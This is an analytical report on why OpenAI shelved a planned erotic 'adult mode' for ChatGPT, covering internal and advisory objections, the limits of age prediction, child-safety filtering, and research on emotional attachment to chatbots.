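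Some of OpenAI's investors similarly asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside," two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Their doubts suggest that adult mode wasn't an obvious source of profit. But the newspaper reported them in March 2026, after months of delays and the scandal over Grok's images, and they don't show what Altman expected the feature to earn when he announced it.

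## Why Beiermeister and others opposed it

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Beiermeister objected that adult mode could harm users, that OpenAI's mechanisms against child-exploitation content were not effective enough, and that the company could not sufficiently wall off adult content from teenagers. Nobody has published these objections in her own words. Other outlets reworded the Journal's paraphrase, and their versions differ in what they suggest she wanted OpenAI to do.

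### What it would have taken to satisfy her

The objection about harm to users is the vaguest. Çelebi (2026) wrote in *Why ChatGPTs upcoming adult mode is causing a civil war at OpenAI* that Beiermeister and other employees were concerned about the feature's potential impact on "specific users," which suggests particular groups. Landymore and Newser don't mention this concern, and no account identifies the groups.

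Whether OpenAI could have met this objection depends on whom she had in mind. If she meant people in an acute crisis, the company could have changed the product to try to recognize them and refuse them sexual conversation, much as Altman had promised to treat such users differently. But if she thought sexual conversations with a chatbot could harm people who had shown no earlier sign of trouble, OpenAI could not have identified them in advance, and her objection would be a reason not to launch at all.

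Beiermeister's concern about child exploitation involved what ChatGPT might write, regardless of who was asking. Better age checks would not address it, because a verified adult could still request a sexual scene involving a child. Landymore combined this concern with the one about teenagers, treating their access to adult content as another weakness in the same guardrails. Newser listed the two concerns separately, which makes more sense because they need different fixes.

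Later reporting suggests that the concern about child exploitation was sound. Avoiding all explicit sex was a fairly simple rule for ChatGPT to follow. In adult mode, it would have had to write explicit scenes but still stop when a character was underage or did not consent. OpenAI was struggling to make it do both, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's March article. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that models trained on data that included sexual content also wrote about bestiality and incest, which engineers had difficulty filtering out.

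These accounts appeared after Beiermeister had left, so they show that the difficulty was real but not what she knew about it. OpenAI could have postponed the launch until the filters passed its tests. Since no filter catches everything, it would have had to decide how many failures to accept. None of the coverage mentions a standard that Beiermeister proposed.

Accounts of Beiermeister's objection about teenagers differ in strength. Newser wrote only that she had voiced concerns about OpenAI's ability to keep minors away from adult material. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* said she had warned colleagues this would be "far harder than executives seemed to believe." If so, she was criticizing her superiors' judgment as well as the software. But the other summaries don't include the remark about executives, and TechRadar may have added it.

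Child safety advocates had publicly raised much the same objection in October, Fortune (2025) reported. TechRadar's article contains two reasons why adult mode could add to the risk from erotica that teenagers can already find online. Teenagers already use ChatGPT for homework and in classrooms, and it can tailor a fantasy to the user in real time, which a published story cannot.

OpenAI could have met this objection with better age checks, or by waiting until it had them. Its age prediction software at one point labeled about 12% of minors as adults. The company could also have required identity documents from every adult mode user, though TechRadar pointed out that people can fool those checks too.

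Two of her three reported objections were reasons to fix adult mode before releasing it, and the third could have been a reason to abandon it. The Journal's sources said she opposed the planned launch, which could mean she wanted OpenAI to delay adult mode or to drop it. OpenAI has not publicly responded to her objections.

### What Steven Adler saw in 2021

OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem before. Steven Adler, who worked there for four years until 2024, described it in a New York Times essay in late October 2025, which DT Next republished in edited form as *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021, the product safety team he led found that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game was producing large amounts of sexual material. In one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd." Some of the fantasies involved children or violent abductions. Players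 started some of them, and the AI started others.

Adler did not name the game, but his description closely matches AI Dungeon, made by Latitude. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, OpenAI found that year that some players were typing words that led the game to generate stories of sexual encounters involving children, and it told Latitude to act immediately. Altman said in a statement at the time, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want."

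Latitude agreed with the ban on sexual content involving children but had trouble enforcing it. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company recalls that OpenAI let it choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked topics such as sex and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own, which it called "rushed." Adult mode would have needed the kind of filter Latitude lacked, one that blocked sexual content involving children but allowed legal sexual content. AI models improved enormously between 2021 and 2025, so the failure of a hurried filter on an early model is weak evidence of what OpenAI could build later. Still, Beiermeister's reported concern about child-exploitation content had a precedent in OpenAI's history.

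After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler supported the ban mainly because of how attached users became. "It's not that erotica is bad per se," he wrote, as quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. Volatile sexual exchanges seemed risky to him, especially for users who appeared to be struggling with their mental health. In a later interview with Wired, quoted in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*, he added that the AI might steer people into erotic role-play even if they hadn't intended it. This matters for Altman's argument about adult freedom, because users have not fully chosen a sexual conversation that the software led them into.

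Adler wanted evidence for Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and he summed up his demand as "Prove it." He proposed that the company publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data. His argument therefore supports launching erotica later if the evidence turns out well, rather than giving it up forever.

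OpenAI had released some figures the same week, including estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. Adler called this a "great first step" but complained that the company had not compared the estimates with those of earlier months. OpenAI did report that ChatGPT's answers had improved, but Adler wanted to know whether users were doing better. The number of distressed users can change for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so a comparison would not have settled the matter, but a sharp rise would have been hard to reconcile with Altman's claim.

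OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the essay. Adler is the only one of the former insiders who has argued in detail, under his own name, against the timing of adult mode, and anyone can check his reasoning. But he left OpenAI the year before Altman's announcement, so he had no inside knowledge of the safeguards the company was preparing.

### Researchers and other employees

Some of the opposition came from the OpenAI researchers who had studied unhealthy attachment to chatbots. The Journal's March article described staff concerns in more detail. Employees warned of compulsive use, conversations drifting toward increasingly extreme content, and users neglecting real social and romantic relationships, according to The Decoder.

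All of these harms would develop slowly, so a safeguard that looks for signs of distress could miss them. If users do come to want more extreme content, filtering would also become harder, because they would be more likely to test the limits of what ChatGPT may write.

OpenAI's researchers had already found it hard to get the product changed in response to their work on emotional attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT when it developed a more humanlike voice feature in 2024. Safety researchers then worked with a team at MIT and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions but weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees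 said that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention adult mode, and the researchers they interviewed may not be the ones who criticized it. Still, the episode helps explain why employees might have doubted that OpenAI would respond quickly if sexual chat proved harmful. It also gives the other side some support, since colleagues who questioned the evidence on attachment may have had honest scientific reasons.

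One senior employee left OpenAI over the issue and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." Engadget repeated the quotation and referred to the employee as "he," so this was not Beiermeister. Like Amanda Askell of Anthropic, he seems to have worried more about relationships with chatbots than about erotica itself.

Other employees doubted that adult mode belonged at OpenAI. The company's charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, for the benefit of humanity. Some staff struggled to reconcile that goal with the engineering effort adult mode required, according to The Next Web. They objected to how OpenAI was spending its time, so better safeguards would not have satisfied them.

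The published accounts contain no reply from OpenAI to these employees. When it shelved adult mode in March, however, the company told the Financial Times that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the effects of erotic chats and users' attachment to AI. It planned to wait for long-term research on both, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. This concedes much of what the researchers had reportedly argued, though OpenAI said only that too little was known to rule out the harm they had warned about.

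### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

The council's eight members were outsiders, but OpenAI had chosen them itself. It had consulted many of them informally earlier in 2025, for example on parental controls, and held a first in-person session with the council the week before Altman's October post. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed only six members by June 2026, without explaining the change:

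| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research director at Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab; studies social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech professor; studies online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College psychologist; creates digital games for mental health |
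| David Mohr | Northwestern University professor; studies technology for treating depression and anxiety |
| Robert K. Ross | Former pediatrician and head of a large health foundation |

These are strong qualifications for judging whether a chatbot might foster dependence or harm teenagers. None of the six biographies mentions research on sexuality or pornography, so the council may have had less expertise in how adults use erotica.

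The council could advise OpenAI but not veto a product. OpenAI asked it to pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on its "product, research, and policy decisions." Adult mode was such a decision, so OpenAI had good reason to consult the council before committing to it.

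It's not clear whether the council raised concerns before OpenAI decided to go ahead with adult mode. OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed the plan. Keegan wrote in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that they were "furious" and that they learned of the decision that month. The Decoder wrote that the company had already told them it would proceed despite their concerns, which implies that they had raised some earlier. Either way, OpenAI had decided before it heard their unanimous objection. The Decoder's subheading describes a unanimous vote, but its article mentions only unanimous pushback, and neither Keegan nor Engadget reports a formal vote.

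The members warned that AI-generated erotica could lead to emotional reliance, meaning that a person depends on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms their life or relationships. They also said that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member, unnamed in the coverage, cited cases in which people had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach."

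By March, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, The Next Web reported. One came from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. Courts have yet to test most of these claims, and The Next Web's account of Raine's case doesn't mention erotica. The council member seems to have been arguing that sexual intimacy would deepen a user's bond with ChatGPT, giving a harmful answer at a bad moment more influence.

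It is unclear from the summaries whether OpenAI fired Beiermeister before or after this January meeting, but she probably did not attend, since OpenAI fired her early that month after a leave of absence. The Journal's February article on her firing mentioned the council's opposition, and Gizmodo, citing that article, reported that the council had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. The Journal did not report the January meeting, the unanimity or the "suicide coach" remark until March. All of OpenAI's chosen advisers shared at least some of Beiermeister's reported concerns, which makes those concerns more credible but is not evidence of why OpenAI fired her.

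On February 27, between the two articles, OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company said it was "working closely" with council experts and would soon let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they might need support. It was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which might catch some of the gradual harms that employees feared. The update does not mention adult mode or the council's objections to it.

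When the Journal asked in March about the council's warning on emotional reliance, OpenAI's spokeswoman said that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. On minors, the company said that its age prediction performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. OpenAI and the council largely agreed that some minors could get through, but they disagreed about whether that was a reason to hold the feature back. The answer depends partly on how many minors would get through and how easily.

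## Whether OpenAI could keep adult content from minors

Fast Company reported that OpenAI planned to keep minors out of adult mode by combining age prediction with age verification. OpenAI applies age prediction to ordinary accounts. It uses verification, by face scan or identity document, mainly to correct mistakes in the predictions.

### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

On January 20, 2026, shortly after firing Beiermeister, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the European Union to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. No single signal proves much, since someone who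 asks about algebra every afternoon could be a 15-year-old or a teacher. The software combines the signals and can override the birth date a user entered at sign-up.

If the software estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT adds protections against content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 also get these protections. OpenAI also promised to "default to a safer experience" when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, much as it had told Fortune in October.

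An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can appeal through Persona, an identity verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives it only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users who pass get the adult version of ChatGPT back, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on their accounts. For everyone else, the prediction can change, so ChatGPT may treat someone as an adult for months and then move them to the teen version.

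The appeal corrects only the mistake of putting an adult in the teen version. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has no reason to complain, so OpenAI depends mostly on its own software to detect that mistake.

### What the 12% figure means

The Journal reported that the system at one point labeled about 12% of minors as adults, a figure that seems to describe age prediction. Engadget blamed OpenAI's "age verification technology," but the company's reply about industry standards concerned its prediction algorithm.

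That reply is hard to check, because neither Engadget nor The Decoder reports which standards OpenAI meant, and OpenAI's explanations of age prediction give no error rate. The two outlets also don't report when OpenAI measured the 12% or on which users. The figure may come from an early version of the software. OpenAI said in January that running the system on real accounts was helping it learn which signals improved accuracy, so the rate could have fallen since.

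About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, according to the same Journal article. If the error rate applied to all of them, the calculation is simple:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

Engadget wrote that this would have meant "millions of minors accessing erotic chats." The Decoder more carefully wrote that it could give millions of teenagers access. Twelve million is an estimate of how many minors ChatGPT would have treated as adults in a given week, and fewer would have seen erotica. A teenager in that group would still have had to turn on adult mode, if OpenAI made it optional, pass any further check and then ask for something explicit. If, for illustration, one in twenty did all of this, 600,000 minors a week would have seen erotica, which would still be a serious failure.

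The 12% may not apply to all 100 million, either. Many teenagers give their real age, and OpenAI puts them in the teen version. If the company measured its error rate only among minors who had claimed to be adults, the number misclassified as adults would be well under 12 million. But if it measured the rate among all minors, the errors would be concentrated among those who had lied. For example, if half of all minors gave their real age and the software never misclassified them, an overall rate of 12% would mean that it misclassified 24% of the rest. Teenagers looking for erotica are probably more likely than others to lie about their age.

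The further check could have mattered most. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults," and if OpenAI had required every adult mode user to go through Persona, a teenager whom the software mistook for an adult would have faced another barrier, making the 12% much less important. However, OpenAI told Fortune that adults could prove their age when the software couldn't confirm it, which suggests that adults it recognized with confidence might not have had to. No published description of adult mode makes clear whether everyone would have had to use Persona. ChatGPT's settings menu currently doesn't offer the check to accounts already treated as adult, so OpenAI would have had to change how it uses Persona to verify everyone.

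Verification also produces errors. An ID contains a date of birth, but a selfie alone provides only an estimate of age, and a 17-year-old can easily look 18. OpenAI's explanations of the system do not include an error rate for Persona's checks.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

Software of this kind typically gives each user a score for how likely they are to be a minor. The company then chooses a threshold and treats everyone who scores above it as under 18. Lowering the threshold identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults.

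The table gives an example with 1,000 users, 100 of them minors. That is roughly ChatGPT's proportion, given OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a safety assessment from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that claim. The looser threshold uses the Journal's 12% error rate, and all the other error rates are invented.

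| Result for 1,000 users | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as minors | 88 | 96 |
| Minors treated as adults | 12 | 4 |
| Adults treated as adults | 855 | 765 |
| Adults treated as minors | 45 | 135 |

With the stricter threshold, the software misses eight fewer minors but puts 90 more adults in the teen version. For a billion users, that would be 8 million minors and 90 million adults. Adults would make up more than half of those in the teen version, 135 out of 231. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold alone reduces one while increasing the other.

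Under the looser threshold in this example, minors are 12 of the 867 people whom ChatGPT treats as adults, or about 1.4%, even though the system misclassifies 12% of minors. A product manager could reasonably think that share meant the system worked well, while someone responsible for child safety would be more concerned about the 12 million minors.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had tagged some adults as teenagers during the January rollout, and that they worried about giving up their privacy to correct the mistake. These complaints don't show how often it happened, but they help explain why OpenAI might have hesitated to make the age test much stricter.

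How strict the age check needed to be depended on what minors could access if it mistook them for adults. In early 2026, ChatGPT was still supposed to avoid explicit erotica, even with users it classified as adults. With adult mode, misclassifying a teenager could have given them access to explicit sexual conversations. An error rate that was tolerable for the existing product could therefore have been too high for adult mode, even if it met industry standards.

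OpenAI could have dealt with part of this problem by setting a second, stricter threshold only for adult mode. An adult who didn't meet it would have lost access to erotica but kept the rest of ChatGPT, so false alarms would have done users less harm. Neither the company's public statements nor the summaries of the Journal's reporting mention such a plan.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the 2026 tests

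OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, five months after it shelved adult mode. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings, rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI applies it automatically to accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Model Spec's section on users under 18 also forbids first-person sexual role-play, even if it isn't explicit.

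Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September, about half of them before the launch and half after. In October it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. But ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play in the tests, and the institute complained mainly about other safeguards. For example, ChatGPT failed to direct a teenager to help in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided beforehand that it should. The rating is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT produced erotica for users it knew to be minors.

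Another of the institute's findings is more relevant to adult mode. On accounts registered as adult, its testers told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked the testers to prove their age.

OpenAI replied that it deliberately uses several signals instead of just accepting a user's stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Meanwhile, the company said, users get some added protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has a reasonable case for not relying on one remark, since people joke, play characters and share accounts. The "many days" of testing may also have been fewer than the 14 that OpenAI says it may need. Still, a user who repeatedly claims to be 13 gives the company strong reason to doubt that they are an adult, and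 in January OpenAI had promised a safer default in doubtful cases, which the interim protections only partly provide.

The delay would have been dangerous if OpenAI had let new accounts use adult mode before the software finished assessing them. OpenAI could have avoided this by making new users wait or by verifying them first, but the tests can't show whether it would have done either. The tests found that, months after OpenAI shelved adult mode, the company's age prediction could still leave an apparent 13-year-old outside the teen version for some time.

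The Youth AI Safety Institute tested only from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not cover voice mode or image generation. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. But in the reply Fried reported, OpenAI explained the age-prediction result and did not deny it.

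Parents would not have been a dependable backup. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's, but the alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute describes cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, so a sexual conversation that involved none of these would not have triggered an alert.

OpenAI has also started to publish its own tests of how its models treat minors, which cover sexual content among other subjects. The results appear in system cards, the company's reports on its models' safety tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an October 2026 update, has a separate section on users under 18. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, another GPT-6 model, OpenAI reported that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

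In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said it built its tests of forbidden content around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The main score is the share of answers that don't break the company's rules, and OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests for users under 18 also concentrate on "challenging" cases, so a 10% failure rate would not mean that the model was giving sexual content to one teenager in ten. Even a model that passed every test could still fail on a request that OpenAI hadn't thought to include.

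These tests also measure a different safeguard from the one behind the 12% figure. They concern how a model should answer someone under 18, so even a perfect score would not help a teenager whom ChatGPT had mistaken for an adult. OpenAI also ran them on models that it still expected to limit erotica for everyone. Adult mode would have needed a model that wrote explicit scenes for adults but not for minors, which is probably harder to get right.

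### Detecting child-exploitation material

Beiermeister's reported doubts about child-exploitation material concerned a different set of safeguards, and OpenAI's public account of these mostly covers images and videos. OpenAI compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn's library. This can detect only material that someone has already identified, so OpenAI relies on Thorn's classifier to look for new material. A company overview from October 2025 lists blocklists and reasoning models among OpenAI's other guardrails.

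Much of this would have been little help with adult mode, which was to produce only text. A story ChatGPT has just written has no earlier copy to match, and an image classifier can't read it. OpenAI's guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, mentions that Thorn's software can also look for signs of exploitation in writing. But adult mode would have depended mainly on ChatGPT's refusals and on software that reads conversations.

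Allowing adult fiction would have made both jobs harder, because ChatGPT and the monitoring software would have had to work out the age of each character in an explicit scene. Fiction often doesn't state a character's age, and the detail that settles it may have appeared many messages earlier.

The number of legal conversations would also have made the illegal or forbidden ones harder to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adults have one million explicit conversations with ChatGPT and that 100 of them involve a minor as a character. A classifier that catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 95 violations, but it would also flag 9,999 conversations that broke no rule. Human reviewers would have to read about 105 permitted conversations for every real violation.

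OpenAI could have reduced the false alarms by flagging fewer conversations, but it would have missed more violations. It could also have let the software act without human review, at the risk of punishing adults for legal fiction. Or it could have hired enough people to read everything, but they would have been reading thousands of customers' private sexual fantasies. A rule against explicit writing avoids most of these problems because ChatGPT refuses to write the material before anyone has to sort it.

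Newer models may be better at the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones, including in serious cases where the danger lies in the wider context. Adult mode would have needed this ability. But the result is not specific to erotica, and the model was released well after OpenAI shelved the feature. This gives some reason to think the problem could eventually be solved, but very little to think OpenAI had solved it by early 2026.

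No outside organization appears to have published a test of how well OpenAI blocks sexual writing about children. Common Sense Media instead examined what teenagers could get from ChatGPT. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Thorn and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah gave feedback on the policy proposals in OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (April 2026). Their feedback doesn't mean they had audited ChatGPT, because the proposals concern how the United States should strengthen its child protection system.

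On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with resources for developers and support for police investigators. It also introduced measures that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The company has therefore kept investing in this work since Beiermeister left. It is not publicly known how often its safeguards failed while she was there or whether she had seen figures on those failures.

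## Whether sexual chat deepens attachment to a chatbot

The advisory council warned that erotica could lead to emotional reliance. This could happen to adults too, so even perfect age checks would not have resolved the concern. The warning is right only if some users become reliant on chatbots, the chatbot helps cause that reliance, and sexual content adds to the effect. There is good evidence that some people become strongly attached and experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner contributes, but very little research isolates the effect of sexual content.

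### How many users show signs of reliance

In its October 2025 post on ChatGPT's improved answers to people in distress, OpenAI also estimated what percentage of users showed signs of a problem in a given week. The table converts these percentages to numbers of users, based on 800 million weekly users, roughly the figure Altman gave that month.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
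|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) made a similar conversion in its headline. Some users showed more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

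To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, checked them with outside clinicians and had its systems look for matches in real conversations. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from worrying attachment, but the published figure counts users with "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment." That description is looser, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT was harming 1.2 million people.

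OpenAI also warned that detecting enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system must also miss some people, and OpenAI published no error rate for false alarms or missed cases.

Earlier research also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for cues such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice, including "power users" who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

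Even among about 6,000 of these power users, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, emotional cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also ran a survey and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority in each group, power users and ordinary voice users, called ChatGPT a friend. People chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent users in general.

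Psychologists are still debating what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence doesn't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. This finding is a reason to be cautious about the word "addiction," but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a small group.

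### Whether using a chatbot causes it

People who are already lonely or distressed may talk to ChatGPT more, so usage records alone can't show that the chatbot made them that way. The MIT and OpenAI researchers therefore also ran an experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This is apparently the study that some OpenAI employees considered too small and not rigorous enough. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

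The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use," meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

Heavier use was linked to worse outcomes on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT beyond the minimum. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made a participant lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

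The randomized comparisons are better evidence of causation, and the differences were small. The table lists these differences in points on each scale, for people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.11 lower | 0.06 lower |
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | 0.03 lower | 0.03 higher |

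Personal conversations slightly reduced dependence, which counts against the idea that more intimate talk always makes people more dependent. However, the personal prompts asked people to reflect on things like gratitude, which is far from a sexual relationship. For voice, the researchers compared people with equal usage, so the result leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking longer. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Still, nothing in these results suggests that making adult mode text-only would have protected users from dependence.

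The study has other weaknesses. It had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so any attachment formed by then counted as part of the starting level. More than 60% of recruits did not finish. Those who did averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to someone who spends hours with a chatbot every night.

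A larger British trial provides stronger evidence that a chatbot's behavior can cause attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one of five versions of the same AI model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations so that some versions were warm and acted as if they wanted a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

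Participants with the warmer versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future, also by about 6 points. Yet they enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues worried most about participants who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

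These are early signs of dependence, not cases of people neglecting their families or jobs. The warm versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest one, which some people seem to have disliked. More intimacy therefore doesn't always lead to more attachment, and an explicit chatbot might put off some of the users who liked a friendly one.

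Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the comparison that the MIT study lacked. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to report that it had helped their relationships with other people. The word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

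That result is reassuring about ordinary adults who try a companion for a few weeks, but less informative about people who seek one out. And because 155 people completed the study, Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a harm that affects one user in a hundred.

### What sexual content adds

None of these experiments varied sexual content. The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research on romantic chatbots as "in its infancy" and reliant on observation instead of randomized trials. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* found no reliable account of why people have sexual chats with chatbots or whether these chats harm or benefit them. That paper appeared in January 2025, nine months before Altman's announcement.

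Replika's removal of erotic role-play from its app was close to an experiment. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that customers felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning. Sex was clearly part of the relationship for these users, but the study doesn't establish that it created the bond. They might have become just as attached to a companion that didn't offer erotic role-play. Some ChatGPT users described losing GPT-4o as losing a partner, although OpenAI's rules had restricted explicit erotica.

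The Replika case also suggests a risk in launching adult mode as a trial. If OpenAI had released it and then withdrawn it because it was causing harm, losing it could have hurt the most attached users.

More direct evidence comes from *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in ongoing romances with AI. One theme in the interviews was sexual exchange that deepened attachment, which is almost exactly what the council feared. The participants may be right about their own feelings, but the researchers recruited only people whose romances had lasted, so they would have missed anyone who tried sexual chat and lost interest.

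*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of users' conversations with companion apps, found that attachment often accompanied dependency, especially as conversations became more intimate. One participant told a chatbot about a real-life relationship and then proposed dating the chatbot instead. The same person was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else." Loneliness and growing intimacy with the chatbot went together in this case, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the attachment.

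An app's design may affect attachment as much as sexual chat does. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults who were or had been in a romance with an AI companion. It concluded that the apps' features worked together to "manufacture intimacy." Companion apps are therefore an imperfect guide to the effects of adult mode, which OpenAI might have designed differently.

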